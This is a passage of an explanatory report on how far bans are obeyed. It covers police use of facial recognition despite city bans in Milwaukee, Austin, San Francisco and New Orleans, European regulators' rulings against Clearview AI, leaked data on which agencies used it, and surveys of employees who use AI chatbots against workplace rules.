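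Many people assumed that the searches had stopped while the police wrote the policy. At a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission on 5 February 2026, the police chief's chief of staff, Heather Hough, asked for some recognition of the department's openness about its past use of facial recognition. About half an hour later, a commissioner, Krissie Fung, asked whether the practice was continuing. Inspector Paul Lao replied, "As needed right now, we are still using" it, according to WUWM's *Milwaukee commission finds out MPD is using facial recognition tech*. The police had not breached any rule, because none required them to stop while they wrote the policy, but the commissioners had treated the promise of future rules as if it were already a restriction.

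The department announced a ban the next day. In an email to city officials, it described a voluntary moratorium on "any and all" use of facial recognition (quoted in Brower, *The correct call*, 2026). The email leaves unclear whether officers may receive results from elsewhere, but the department had been running its searches through neighbouring forces, so a ban that allowed such requests would have changed almost nothing. The chief can lift the moratorium once a policy is ready. The commission could not have imposed a lasting ban itself, because the state legislature had removed its power to make police policy, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

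In September 2026 the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported that prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which investigators had used facial recognition. The ban applied to new searches and did not require anyone to review old ones. A defendant could be on trial months after the ban because a search had led detectives to him. Even if the later evidence against him were strong, he would still have an interest in knowing how the police first came to suspect him.

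Defendants do not always find out that police used facial recognition. District Attorney Kent Lovern said his office gives the defence whatever information it receives about the technology. In one 2021 case, a search by another agency had produced about five possible suspects, and prosecutors disclosed all of them. But prosecutors can disclose only what the police tell them, and Lovern's chief deputy acknowledged that prosecutors do not always hear about early leads at first. Public defenders train their lawyers to look for vague phrases such as "investigative lead", which may indicate an undisclosed face search.

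The ACLU of Wisconsin requested the files of 16 cases that the police had presented to city commissions as examples of the technology's value. Its advocacy director, Amanda Merkwae, told the commission in February that the police reports in "a handful" of these cases did not mention facial recognition. By September she said this was true of "many" of the cases, so the exact number is unclear. Someone searching police reports for the term would have missed cases that the department itself had publicised.

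Milwaukee's officers may soon have another way to get facial recognition results. The county sheriff's office revealed on 16 February that it had signed an intent to contract with Biometrica but had no formal deal yet, according to KFIZ's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*. If the deal goes ahead, city detectives will have colleagues in the same county with the software, much as Austin's officers had in Leander. That would give them an opportunity to break the ban, but it doesn't show that anyone will.

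### How much use remained

These cases show that police don't always stop using facial recognition once a city bans it, but bans may still greatly reduce its use. New York has no such ban, and its police have run thousands of searches in a single year. San Francisco has roughly a tenth of New York's population, so a proportionate number would be in the hundreds, but its police have admitted to five or six searches in total.

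The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to change that comparison. If the annual report caught one search in ten, the six known searches would imply 60, or about 30 a year if they all took place in 2020 and 2021. Austin's 13 results over about 20 months amount to roughly eight a year. The emails would need to have missed about 97 percent of the activity for the real figure to exceed 250 a year.

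A miss rate that high is unlikely but possible. MacMillan's Austin figures cover exchanges with one neighbouring force, and officers could have asked others or used the phone. Stanley says officers in New Orleans contacted Project NOLA through personal phones, calls and texts as well as email. If Boudin was right about the fliers, the most common kind of request in San Francisco would not appear in any count.

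Bans may reduce use even when officers can get around them, because doing so takes effort. An Austin detective had to know whom to ask in Leander, write to him and wait for a favour, while a detective with her own Clearview account could have searched within minutes. The extra effort may also concentrate the remaining searches in serious cases, where officers feel most justified in breaking the rule and where a false match could do the most harm.

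Measuring the reduction would require figures from before the bans, and these are mostly missing. San Francisco's police were not running the software themselves when the ban passed, but it is unclear how often they had asked other agencies for help. MacMillan gives no figure for Austin from before June 2020. Officers there discovered the route through Leander after the ban, so it may have been new. In Pittsburgh, council member Ricky Burgess said when the 2020 ban passed that the city was already using facial recognition through the state, and he called the measure "window dressing". The city's police later told MacMillan that they did not use the technology. Neither Burgess nor the police gave a number, and the police may have meant "use" in the same narrow sense that New Orleans adopted.

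Milwaukee's figures are not much better. The ACLU of Wisconsin asked the police department for records of individual searches. Five months later, after the ACLU had threatened to sue, the department replied that it did not track them. A search of city email found the term "facial recognition" in 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025, but this can't be used to count police searches because news articles, policy debates and residents' complaints would also contain the term. The police chief told the commission in February 2026 that the department had begun to keep a log, with entries going back only to 2024. If the department publishes and maintains that log, Milwaukee could become one of the few cities where outsiders can compare use before and after a ban.

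New Orleans is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that restrictions reduce use. Before the 2020 ban, the only known use was officers emailing photos to the state police. A few years later, about 200 cameras were scanning faces continuously and sending alerts to officers' phones. The ordinance probably did not cause this growth, which came from a private group offering the technology to police. Without the ordinance, the city might have built its own live system, which Kirkpatrick favoured, so use may have grown less than it otherwise would have.

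The violations in these cities became public because persistent people looked for them: Hofer in San Francisco, Wollenweber in New Orleans, the ACLU's state branches and the Post's reporters. Many smaller cities with bans may have nobody who files records requests. On the other hand, cities where police obey the ban probably receive less attention, because a reporter who requests a year of police emails and finds no forbidden searches is unlikely to get a front-page story. The known cases therefore cannot show what share of the 21 cities and counties have had violations.

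The agencies that run the searches could supply much of the missing information. Leander's police could list the searches they ran for Austin, and Sena's centre could list the leads it sent to San Francisco. Lagarde says he requires a case number for every facial recognition request from law enforcement, and in December 2025 he was planning a website that would show how many requests each agency made. If he includes the New Orleans police, the public will see how many requests the department made, although the department does not regard those requests as "use".

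## Clearview AI and what regulators' findings establish

The officer in Leander who ran face searches for Austin's detectives used Clearview AI, whose database several European regulators have found illegal. Most of these rulings don't establish whether police in the regulator's country used Clearview or, if they did, whether they have stopped. The rulings concern what the company did with people's photographs, which a regulator can judge without knowing who searched them.

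CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), a decision by the French data protection authority, describes how the product works. Clearview's software copies images of faces, including pictures of children and stills from videos, from freely accessible web pages. It turns each face into a template, a string of numbers calculated from points on the face, and stores the templates in a searchable database. When a customer uploads a photo of someone, the software calculates a template for it, compares it with the stored ones and returns the most similar pictures, each with a link to the page it came from. Clearview does not identify the person, so the customer has to follow the links, which may lead to a social media account or a newspaper article with a name.

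Whether Clearview processes the faces of a country's residents is therefore a separate question from whether local bodies search with its software. In 2022 it was processing British residents' faces, although British police were probably no longer its customers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found in its *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) that five British law enforcement agencies had run about 721 searches, some of them duplicates, in a trial that finished before the end of 2020. By May 2022 the ICO was satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that Clearview was not offering its service to customers established in the UK. Customers elsewhere could still search for British faces, because Clearview had apparently done nothing to remove them. The ICO's finding about UK customers would not rule out a British officer asking a foreign colleague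 for a search, as Austin's detectives did.

### Residents' faces in the database

Clearview told the ICO in July 2020 that it could not say how many images of UK residents it held, so the regulator had to infer that there were many. The ICO reasoned that a trial with British police would have been pointless without British faces, and some of the searches had returned matches. It also cited the more than 10 billion images claimed on Clearview's website, the company's failure to take any steps to exclude people in the UK, and the fact that social media and messaging sites reached 98 percent of the country's online adults. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to see how the database could have held only a few British faces.

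The CNIL had more direct evidence about one person. A woman asked Clearview for her data, and after seven letters and more than four months the company sent her the results of a search for her face. For everyone else in France, the CNIL relied on the same kind of inference as the ICO and concluded that the processing was likely to affect several million people there.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company with no base in the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring how people in the EU behave. The CNIL held that Clearview's search results amount to a profile, because they combine someone's pictures with web pages that may reveal their tastes, politics or religion. A customer who repeats the search later can also see what has changed. The CNIL found that Clearview had no legal basis for the processing, reasoning that people who post photos publicly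 may expect strangers to look at them but do not expect a company to use them to build facial recognition software. The CNIL fined Clearview 20 million euros and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already held.

Other authorities reached similar conclusions. Italy and Greece had each already fined Clearview 20 million euros, as *French DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* notes. In 2023 Austria's authority upheld one person's complaint and ordered Clearview to delete their data, but imposed no fine. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined the company 30.5 million euros and issued four orders that effectively required it to cease its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). All of these decisions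 rest on data protection law, not on the AI Act's later ban on scraping faces.

A regulator can reach this kind of decision even if Clearview has no local customers. The CNIL asked Clearview which organisations in France and the rest of the EU used its service, but the CNIL's decision names none. The Austrian decision is narrower still because it concerns a single complainant, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the Austrian police used Clearview.

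In the French case, Clearview answered only part of the CNIL's questionnaire, ignored the order that followed and two reminders, and sent nobody to the hearing. A contested hearing might have exposed mistakes in the CNIL's reasoning about profiles or legal grounds, but it probably would not have changed the basic facts about scraping and searching, which Clearview itself advertises.

### Clearview's objection and the British appeals

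Clearview has told European regulators that their law does not apply to it, saying it has no office or customers in the EU. It rejected the French regulator's authority, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

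This reply hardly disputes the facts, because a company can have no customers in France and still hold images of millions of French faces. If the statement about customers is true, it is useful evidence on the separate question of local use, since it would mean that French and Dutch police were not buying searches. They could still have used free trials in earlier years.

British judges have now considered the objection at two levels. In May 2022 the ICO announced that it had fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, overturned the fine. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), it did so because Clearview served only law enforcement and national security bodies outside the UK and EU, and those bodies' contractors. The tribunal held that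 this put Clearview's processing outside the scope of both versions of the GDPR.

The Upper Tribunal, the next court up, reversed that ruling in October 2025. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), monitoring behaviour can include automatically collecting and storing data so that someone else can later use it to profile people, even if no human watches them. The judges also held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by its customers.

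Biometric Update's headline *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* overstates the ruling. The Upper Tribunal decided that the ICO had the power to act, and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than four years after the fine, no British tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law. In 2023, the First-tier Tribunal had ruled for Clearview because of who its customers were. It accepted that the processing was connected with monitoring people in the UK, and did not find that British faces were missing from the database.

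In December 2025, Clearview obtained permission to appeal again, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the case for 19 to 21 October 2026, and its judgment was apparently still pending in early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether working for foreign governments exempts it. Rijo's account of Clearview's position comes from a court document by Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator in the case, so the company might describe its arguments differently.

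A victory for Clearview would leave the ICO without the power to fine it or order the deletion, but would not remove any British faces from the database.

### Whether Clearview paid or deleted anything

The CNIL's 2022 order gave Clearview two months to comply and threatened a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, according to *Facial recognition*, a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's regulators coordinate their work. In April 2023 the CNIL added a penalty of 5.2 million euros. The lack of proof was enough for the penalty because the law expects a company to be able to demonstrate its compliance. It is less conclusive as evidence of what happened to the images, since a company that denies a regulator's authority might not write to it even if it had deleted everything.

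Other facts make deletion very unlikely, though. Clearview has insisted throughout that European law does not require it to delete anything. It would also struggle to find the right images if, as it told the ICO in 2020, it cannot tell how many of them show residents of a given country. According to the CNIL, the database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022. If the title of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), a Czech feature on the face-search industry, refers to Clearview's database, the database has tripled since the French order. That growth would not prove that French or British faces are still there, since Clearview could have left them out while adding others, but it has never said that it does this.

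Clearview's arguments in court also suggest that it had not removed British faces from its database. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's claim that an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview had already removed those faces, it would have little reason to fear such an order.

The Dutch authority went further than the French and said that Clearview had not stopped the violations after the investigation. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that the company faced up to 5.1 million euros in further penalties if it disobeyed the orders. Clearview had not objected to the decision, so it could no longer appeal. The authority announced the decision on 3 September 2024, but it dates from 16 May. The EDPB notice about "still ongoing violations" is therefore evidence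 about the spring of 2024 and cannot show how Clearview responded to the orders.

It is harder to find out whether Clearview has paid its fines. CPO Magazine's *Overdue Data Protection Fine for Clearview AI Facial Recognition Software* reported that the company had failed to pay the French fine, but the notice about the 5.2 million euro penalty mentions only the missing proof of compliance. It is unclear whether Clearview has paid the Italian and Dutch fines, though its description of a fine as unenforceable suggests that it did not intend to pay. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's ability to enforce the GDPR that is going badly so far.

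In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A complaint is a request for prosecutors to investigate, so it is not yet evidence of anything beyond what the regulators had already found. In the United States, a federal appeals court threw out a class-action settlement with Clearview in July 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). The settlement would have established little about Clearview's conduct even if it had survived, because parties usually settle to avoid a ruling on the facts.

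The Dutch regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, also said that Clearview's lawbreaking "makes using the services of Clearview illegal" and that Dutch organisations using it could expect hefty fines, Euronews (2024) reported. A regulator can give such a warning without having found any users, and may hope that the warning will make it unnecessary to look for them, so Wolfsen's statement does not establish that the regulator had caught Dutch police using Clearview.

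### Findings against police forces

Decisions against Clearview's users are much better evidence of local use. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about 250,000 euros, after finding that some employees had used Clearview without authorisation. That September Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Police Board over a trial in early 2020, in which a National Bureau of Investigation unit that works on child sexual abuse had used Clearview to try to identify victims.

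Each decision establishes that a named police force used the software, and the police accepted that the searches had taken place. However, particular employees or a particular unit ran those searches some time before the ruling. Neither decision shows that the force was still using Clearview when the regulator ruled, or covers every other public body in the country that might have tried it.

The Swedish authority also told the police to make sure, as far as possible, that Clearview erased the images officers had uploaded, and the Finnish ombudsman told the police to ask the company to erase them. A police force has no obvious way to check whether a private company in another country has erased images from its database.

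Canada's national police force, the RCMP, at first incorrectly told the federal privacy commissioner's office that it was not using Clearview. In February 2020, it publicly acknowledged its use, which it described as limited and mainly for finding child victims of online sexual exploitation. In June 2021, the commissioner concluded that the RCMP had broken the federal Privacy Act and could not satisfactorily account for most of its searches. The RCMP's correction had therefore also been misleading, at least about the purpose of the searches.

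Clearview withdrew from the Canadian market in July 2020, almost a year before the commissioner published his findings. The use he described had therefore ended because the supplier left, not because of his ruling.

### The leaked search data

The broadest evidence about Clearview's users came from data leaked to BuzzFeed News by a source who declined to be named. In April 2021 the outlet published a list of 1,803 publicly funded US agencies whose employees appeared to have run at least one Clearview search between 2018 and February 2020. The data showed almost 340,000 searches. The New York Police Department had the most, with over 11,000 run by more than 40 people. The users also included staff at Washington state's Department of Fish and Wildlife and, apparently, two high schools. Outside the US, BuzzFeed News found almost 14,000 searches by 88 agencies in 24 countries, according to Digital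 Watch's *Investigation reveals use of Clearview AI software in 24 countries*.

The reporters contacted all 1,803 US agencies on the list. 337 confirmed that their employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied any use and 1,159 did not answer. The confirmations are strong evidence, because an agency has little to gain from admitting to searches that never happened. For an agency that did not answer, the only evidence is its presence on the list.

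BuzzFeed News' data on Clearview use is useful evidence, but it can be wrong. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* says that reporters found misspelled names and organisations listed in the wrong state, corrected the errors they could confirm, and removed any entity whose existence they could not establish. It also warns that an agency's presence on the list does not mean the reporters had confirmed that it used the tool, or that its managers had approved. But in an earlier report on leaked Clearview logs, BuzzFeed News said it had authenticated them, and 337 separate confirmations would be hard to explain if the later data were invented.

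A search in this data also does not necessarily mean a police investigation, because Clearview encouraged officers to try the software on friends and family. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, said he had tested it with his own photos, got no matches and concluded that it did not work as advertised. The list is therefore best read as showing agencies where somebody probably tried Clearview, with use ranging from a brief trial to thousands of searches.

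The data stops in February 2020. Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for free trials after March that year, so the pattern of use may have changed. The company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, claimed that 3,100 agencies had used the software by March 2021, but he had an obvious interest in reporting a large number. Neither figure shows whether a particular police department uses Clearview today.

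For some places with bans, the dates are precise enough to show that police use continued after the ban. Alameda's council voted to prohibit facial recognition in December 2019, but its police officers kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials knowing. The data shows nearly 550 searches by Alameda officers over the whole period. It is unclear how many came after the vote, so this case proves that officers breached the ban but not how often.

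The Los Angeles Police Department banned commercial facial recognition in November 2020, after BuzzFeed News asked about nearly 475 searches that more than 25 officers and investigators had already run. A deputy chief said the searches had not been authorised. Someone who knew only about the ban might have assumed that the department had never used such products. Five agencies told BuzzFeed News that they would pause or ban Clearview because of its questions, and their new restrictions were a direct result of earlier use.

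### Mistaken denials

Representatives of 69 public bodies told BuzzFeed News that their employees had not used Clearview, then looked further and found that they had. Eric Thunberg, a police captain in Chula Vista, California, said, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own." A more thorough search showed that a few officers had signed up on their own in 2019 and used the software to investigate threats against schools. The police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied any use before finding that one officer had run nearly 800 searches during a year-long free trial.

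These people may have been unaware of the use rather than lying, because Clearview offered free trials directly to individual officers, who could sign up with a work email address. A trial left no contract, invoice or council vote, so a manager who checked the usual records would find nothing. Colleagues might not know either. In Leawood, Kansas, a police crime analyst tried Clearview before learning that a detective in the same department was already using it. Officials at 34 public bodies said they had found employees using the software without approval.

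Case files were not a reliable record of Clearview use either. In November 2019, an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked one in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports. The Gainesville officer replied that it was fine to "keep it general" and mention "investigative techniques".

Other denials were narrower than they sounded. The Alabama attorney general's office said it "had no contracts with Clearview AI", which could be true even if somebody there had used a free trial. The data listed nearly 7,500 searches by employees of US Customs and Border Protection. The agency said it did not use the software for its biometric entry-exit mission, but that statement did not cover its other work.

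In BuzzFeed's figures, 69 agencies denied using Clearview and later found that they had been wrong. They make up about a third of the agencies that initially denied use if BuzzFeed's count of 210 denials includes them, and about a quarter (69 of 279) if it does not. The real error rate could be higher, because some agencies may never have looked again. The Bergen County Sheriff's Office in New Jersey denied using Clearview although the data listed more than 7,800 searches by its staff, so either the denial or the data was badly wrong.

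Those shares can't be applied to every organisation that denies using an AI tool. The reporters were asking agencies that the leaked data had already linked to Clearview, so a denial from one of them was much more likely to be wrong than a denial from an agency picked at random. The reporters could also tell an agency that its own employees appeared in the data, which gave it a reason to check again. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," Thunberg told them.

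Official surveys can have the same problem. According to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview Ai*, the outlet's index of its reporting on the company, a US government watchdog may have missed some Clearview use. If a survey asks headquarters which tools an agency uses, and headquarters doesn't know about the trial accounts, an honest answer will omit them. A denial is better evidence when the agency explains what it checked. Reviewing contracts can rule out a purchase, but finding a free trial may require asking officers or searching their email for Clearview's sign-up messages.

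## Employees who use AI tools against workplace rules

Many office workers now use chatbots without telling their managers, just as police officers signed up for free Clearview trials without telling theirs. Employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved is commonly called shadow AI. Most employers have not banned AI tools, though articles about shadow AI often describe staff defying a ban. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that only about 6 percent of workers in Denmark in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots said in late 2024 that their employer prohibited chatbots. In the United States, 11 percent of employed people said in November 2025 that their employer prohibited AI tools, according to *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

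These figures do not show that American employers are stricter. The Danish survey covered only chatbots and was limited to eleven occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The American survey, conducted a year later, covered AI tools in general and sampled the whole population.

A further 37 percent of the American respondents said their workplace did not offer AI tools. These workers may still be allowed to use a free chatbot, so counting them with respondents whose workplaces ban AI would make bans look more than four times as common as they are.

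Restrictions were more common when ChatGPT was new. Many Danish employers limited its use at first because they worried about confidential data and inaccurate answers. The remaining bans are in occupations where those worries are strongest, such as financial advice and legal work.

### Use by employer policy in Denmark

The Danish figures come from a survey by Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 of them, at 7,000 workplaces, completed the questionnaire. A response rate of about one in five could bias the results if people who like AI were more likely to respond. To check for this, the researchers randomly varied the lottery prize offered to participants from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew more people, but the share who reported using chatbots barely changed.

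The questionnaire asked, "What is your employer's policy regarding the use of AI chatbots?" Respondents could answer that their employer allowed and encouraged use, allowed but did not encourage it, did not allow it, or had no policy. They could also answer that they did not know. It also asked whether the employer had its own chatbot and whether it had arranged training.

Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide an in-house chatbot or offer training, about 41 percent had used a chatbot for work at least once and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted these figures for differences in occupation, age, gender and experience.

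The 41 percent figure covers workers whose employers ban chatbots, but also workers whose employers allow chatbots without encouraging them, workers whose employers have no policy, and workers who do not know the policy. It therefore does not show how many people use chatbots despite a ban. Only about a tenth of the workers without encouragement reported a ban. If the proportion is similar in the group behind the 41 percent figure, the figure could be that high even if nobody under a ban used a chatbot, as long as about 46 percent of the others did.

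In the same survey, workers who reported a ban still used chatbots at roughly a third of the baseline rate. About 60 percent of all respondents had used a chatbot for work, so the rate under bans was probably around 20 percent. Women in these occupations use chatbots less than comparable men, and about 80 percent of that gap remained under bans. Men were therefore over-represented among those who used the tools despite a ban.

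The 20 percent figure may include people who never broke a ban, because the question covers any past use for work. A bank adviser who tried ChatGPT before her employer banned it, or only in a previous job, would count as a user. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that just over 1 percent of workers in these occupations had used a chatbot for work and had an employer that prohibited it (0.06 × 0.2).

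### Breaking policy in 47 countries

A much larger share of workers say they have broken some rule about AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Over half avoided revealing when they had used AI and presented its output as their own. The employee findings come from more than 32,000 workers. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm.

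The survey by Gillespie and colleagues asked people how often they had done various things, on a scale from "never" to "very often". In the student version, the item on rules reads "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". The study reports that 59 percent of students had done this, including 20 percent who answered "rarely" and 39 percent who had done it at least sometimes. The overall measure of employees' inappropriate and complacent use also counts "rarely". The "almost half" of employees reported to have broken policy probably includes many who did so once or twice.

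Employees can break a workplace policy by using AI even if their employer has not banned it. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, so many of the breaches must have involved other rules, most obviously those on confidential information. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a public chatbot may be breaking a data policy that is older than ChatGPT. Almost half of employees admitted uploading sensitive company information, such as financial, sales or customer data.

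Concealment is even weaker evidence of rule-breaking, because an employee may hide permitted use for fear that colleagues will think less of her work. The study also found that three in five employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, but this doesn't measure how many employees misuse it, because dozens of people can know about the same colleague.

### Two surveys by companies with something to sell

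The highest figure comes from a survey for PagerDuty, a software company. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents had used AI tools at work although they believed company policy did not permit it. Wakefield Research conducted the survey in April 2026 among 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all working outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

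Janke describes this number as a share of office professionals in one sentence and as a share of workers who have used AI in another. If 80 percent of the sample had used AI, for example, the second reading would mean that 53 percent of all respondents had broken what they believed were the rules. Either way, the number covers anyone who had done so at least once and doesn't measure how often they did.

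The survey also suggests that employers discover a good deal of shadow AI use. Of the employees who had used AI outside company policy, 53 percent had received informal feedback and 48 percent had faced formal consequences such as a warning. If those answers are accurate, many people break the rules despite a real risk of punishment. But 48 percent seems high for something people can do unseen on a phone, so some respondents may have interpreted "consequences" loosely.

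The second commercial survey does cover bans. Section's *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company* reports that at companies that ban AI, 43 percent of knowledge workers use it regularly, compared with 64 percent who use it at companies with no stated position. Section sells employers a product to improve their staff's AI skills. Its article is undated, so the figures may describe the same period as the Danish survey or a later one. The article also reports that 11 percent of companies ban AI. The New York Fed's figure for workers is also 11 percent.

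That 43 percent who used AI "regularly" includes people who used it infrequently. Nearly 6 percent used it daily and another 17 percent at least once a week, which leaves about 20 percent who used it less than weekly. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with one email a month could count as a regular user. At the companies with no position, at least 33 percent used AI weekly, so the gap between the two groups is 10 points or more for weekly use and 21 points for any use.

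Section's figures show that bans do not eliminate AI use, but they are consistent with bans preventing about a third of it. They therefore do not establish Section's conclusion that "Banning it doesn't work".

### Why the figures disagree

A single workforce can produce all of these kinds of figure at once. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees:

- 100 work in a department that bans AI, and 20 of them use it anyway.
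- 300 have an approved chatbot and a rule against giving it customer data. Of these, 200 use the chatbot, and 100 of those users break the rule.
- 600 have no approved tool and no policy, and 300 of them use free chatbots.

Of the employees under the ban, 20 percent break it, but they make up only 2 percent of all employees. Of the 520 people who use AI, 120 (23 percent) break some rule. Across the firm, 320 employees (32 percent) use a tool that the firm has not approved. A journalist could report any of these percentages as the extent of shadow AI.

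Trends are just as easy to misread. If another 200 people in the last group start using free chatbots, unapproved use rises from 32 to 52 percent with no additional breaches of the ban. A headline reporting a sharp rise in shadow AI would be accurate, but readers would be wrong to conclude that more employees were defying their employers.

Differences in workplace policy probably explain most of the gap between the Danish figures and PagerDuty's. In PagerDuty's sample, 86 percent believed their company had formal AI policies. Blanket bans are rare, so most of those policies presumably allow some tools and some tasks. Employees have more rules to break under a detailed policy than under none. If a company approves one chatbot, for example, using any other may be a violation.

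Workers also report what they believe the policy is, which may differ from what their employer wrote. About 18 percent of the Danish respondents did not know their employer's policy, roughly three times as many as reported a ban. Some of them may have been working under a ban they did not know about. Conversely, an employee who wrongly believes that a tool is forbidden would count towards PagerDuty's 66 percent.

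Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed colleagues within the same workplace, so they could test how far their perceptions matched. Workers were much more likely to say their employer encouraged chatbots if their colleagues said so too, which supports treating encouragement as a real feature of the workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard did not run the same test for bans, which employers may announce less clearly.

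Both commercial surveys support a sales pitch. Janke recommends redirecting employees' enthusiasm into "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale", and Section recommends training. This gives the companies a reason to choose broad questions and lead with the largest answer, though their numbers may still be accurate. The economists had no product to sell, and their estimate of use under bans is less than half of Section's. Part of that difference may be due to the surveys' dates, countries or wording.

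### Why people carry on

The simplest reason employees use AI tools against the rules is that the tools help with their work. Even where Danish employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 70 percent of users said they saved time, and about 15 percent said they saved more than an hour on the days they used them. In the American survey, Liberty Street Economics found that 66 percent of users thought AI made them more productive, although 19 percent said their tasks took longer because they were still learning. An employee with too much to do benefits the same day, while the harm a ban is meant to prevent, such as a leak of client data, is unlikely on any one occasion and would fall mainly on the employer and the client.

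Employees also face pressure from competition. Half of those in the 47-country study felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI. If some members of a team use a forbidden tool to write reports in half the time, those who obey the ban may look slow to a manager who does not know the others are using it.

Employers can't easily cut off access to AI tools. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work choose free public products over ones their employer provides. These products need only a browser and perhaps a personal account, so employees can still use them on their own phones if the sites are blocked on company laptops. PagerDuty found that 89 percent of people who used AI for their jobs had first used it outside work. By the time an employer writes a rule, many of its staff already have accounts and use the tools regularly.

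Rules are also often unclear. Among PagerDuty's respondents who used AI for work, 29 percent were unsure whether their employer permitted it. An employee told not to use "unapproved AI tools" has to work out whether the rule covers the summary at the top of a search page or the writing assistant in her email program. People who can't tell may prefer not to ask, because the answer could be no. In the same survey, 39 percent said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk being told they weren't allowed to.

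An approved alternative does not always solve the problem. In Denmark, reported gains were somewhat smaller where employers provided in-house chatbots and training without encouraging use. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such employers may be trying mainly to prevent misuse. An employee whose approved chatbot is slow, or can't open the file she needs summarised, has an obvious reason to go back to the one she uses at home. In PagerDuty's survey, 72 percent of respondents believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team that manages it. Some of them are surely right, since a central team can't know every job in a large company, but they may be poor judges of legal or security risks they never see.

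Gillespie and colleagues found that managers were more likely than other employees to use AI at work. High earners were also more likely than others to break AI policies, even after the researchers accounted for how often they used AI. The researchers suggest that senior people may feel their position entitles them to decide how to use AI, or may have formed their habits before any guidelines existed. In a PagerDuty survey, 81 percent of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. A manager who uses a forbidden chatbot is badly placed to discipline somebody else for it, and her staff may reasonably conclude that the rule is a formality.

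Training does not seem to remove the problem. In the 47-country study, 63 percent of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46 percent of those without. The trained employees were also more likely to check AI output critically, so they were not simply careless. Training may give people the confidence to make their own exceptions to the rules, or the keenest users may be more likely to seek out training.

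Most of this evidence is people's own accounts of their motives, and PagerDuty's list of reasons comes from a vendor's questionnaire. Such evidence can identify plausible reasons but can't show how much each one contributes. A clearer memo might help a great deal if unclear rules were the main cause, but it would do little to change the behavior of employees who understand the ban and think it is wrong.

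### Lower use under bans

Both surveys that report separately on employers with bans found less AI use there. Based on Section's figures, regular use was about a third lower than at companies with no position. The difference was larger in Denmark, where 20 percent of workers under bans had used a chatbot, roughly a third of the baseline. These results don't fit the common claim that employees will use AI regardless of the rules.

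The Danish comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because many workers without a ban had employers who promoted chatbots. A fairer benchmark is workers whose employers offered no encouragement, chatbot or training. Of these, 41 percent used chatbots, and the rate under bans was about half that.

Even this gap may be partly or wholly a selection effect. A law firm that handles confidential cases may ban AI tools and also employ cautious lawyers who would avoid public chatbots anyway. Comparing people within the same occupation removes part of this problem. The size, age, productivity and ownership of firms explain less than 1 percent of the remaining variation in who reports a ban, so firms with bans do not differ much from other firms on these measures. But the data do not directly measure how sensitive a firm's information is or how its managers feel about AI, which are the differences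 most likely to matter.

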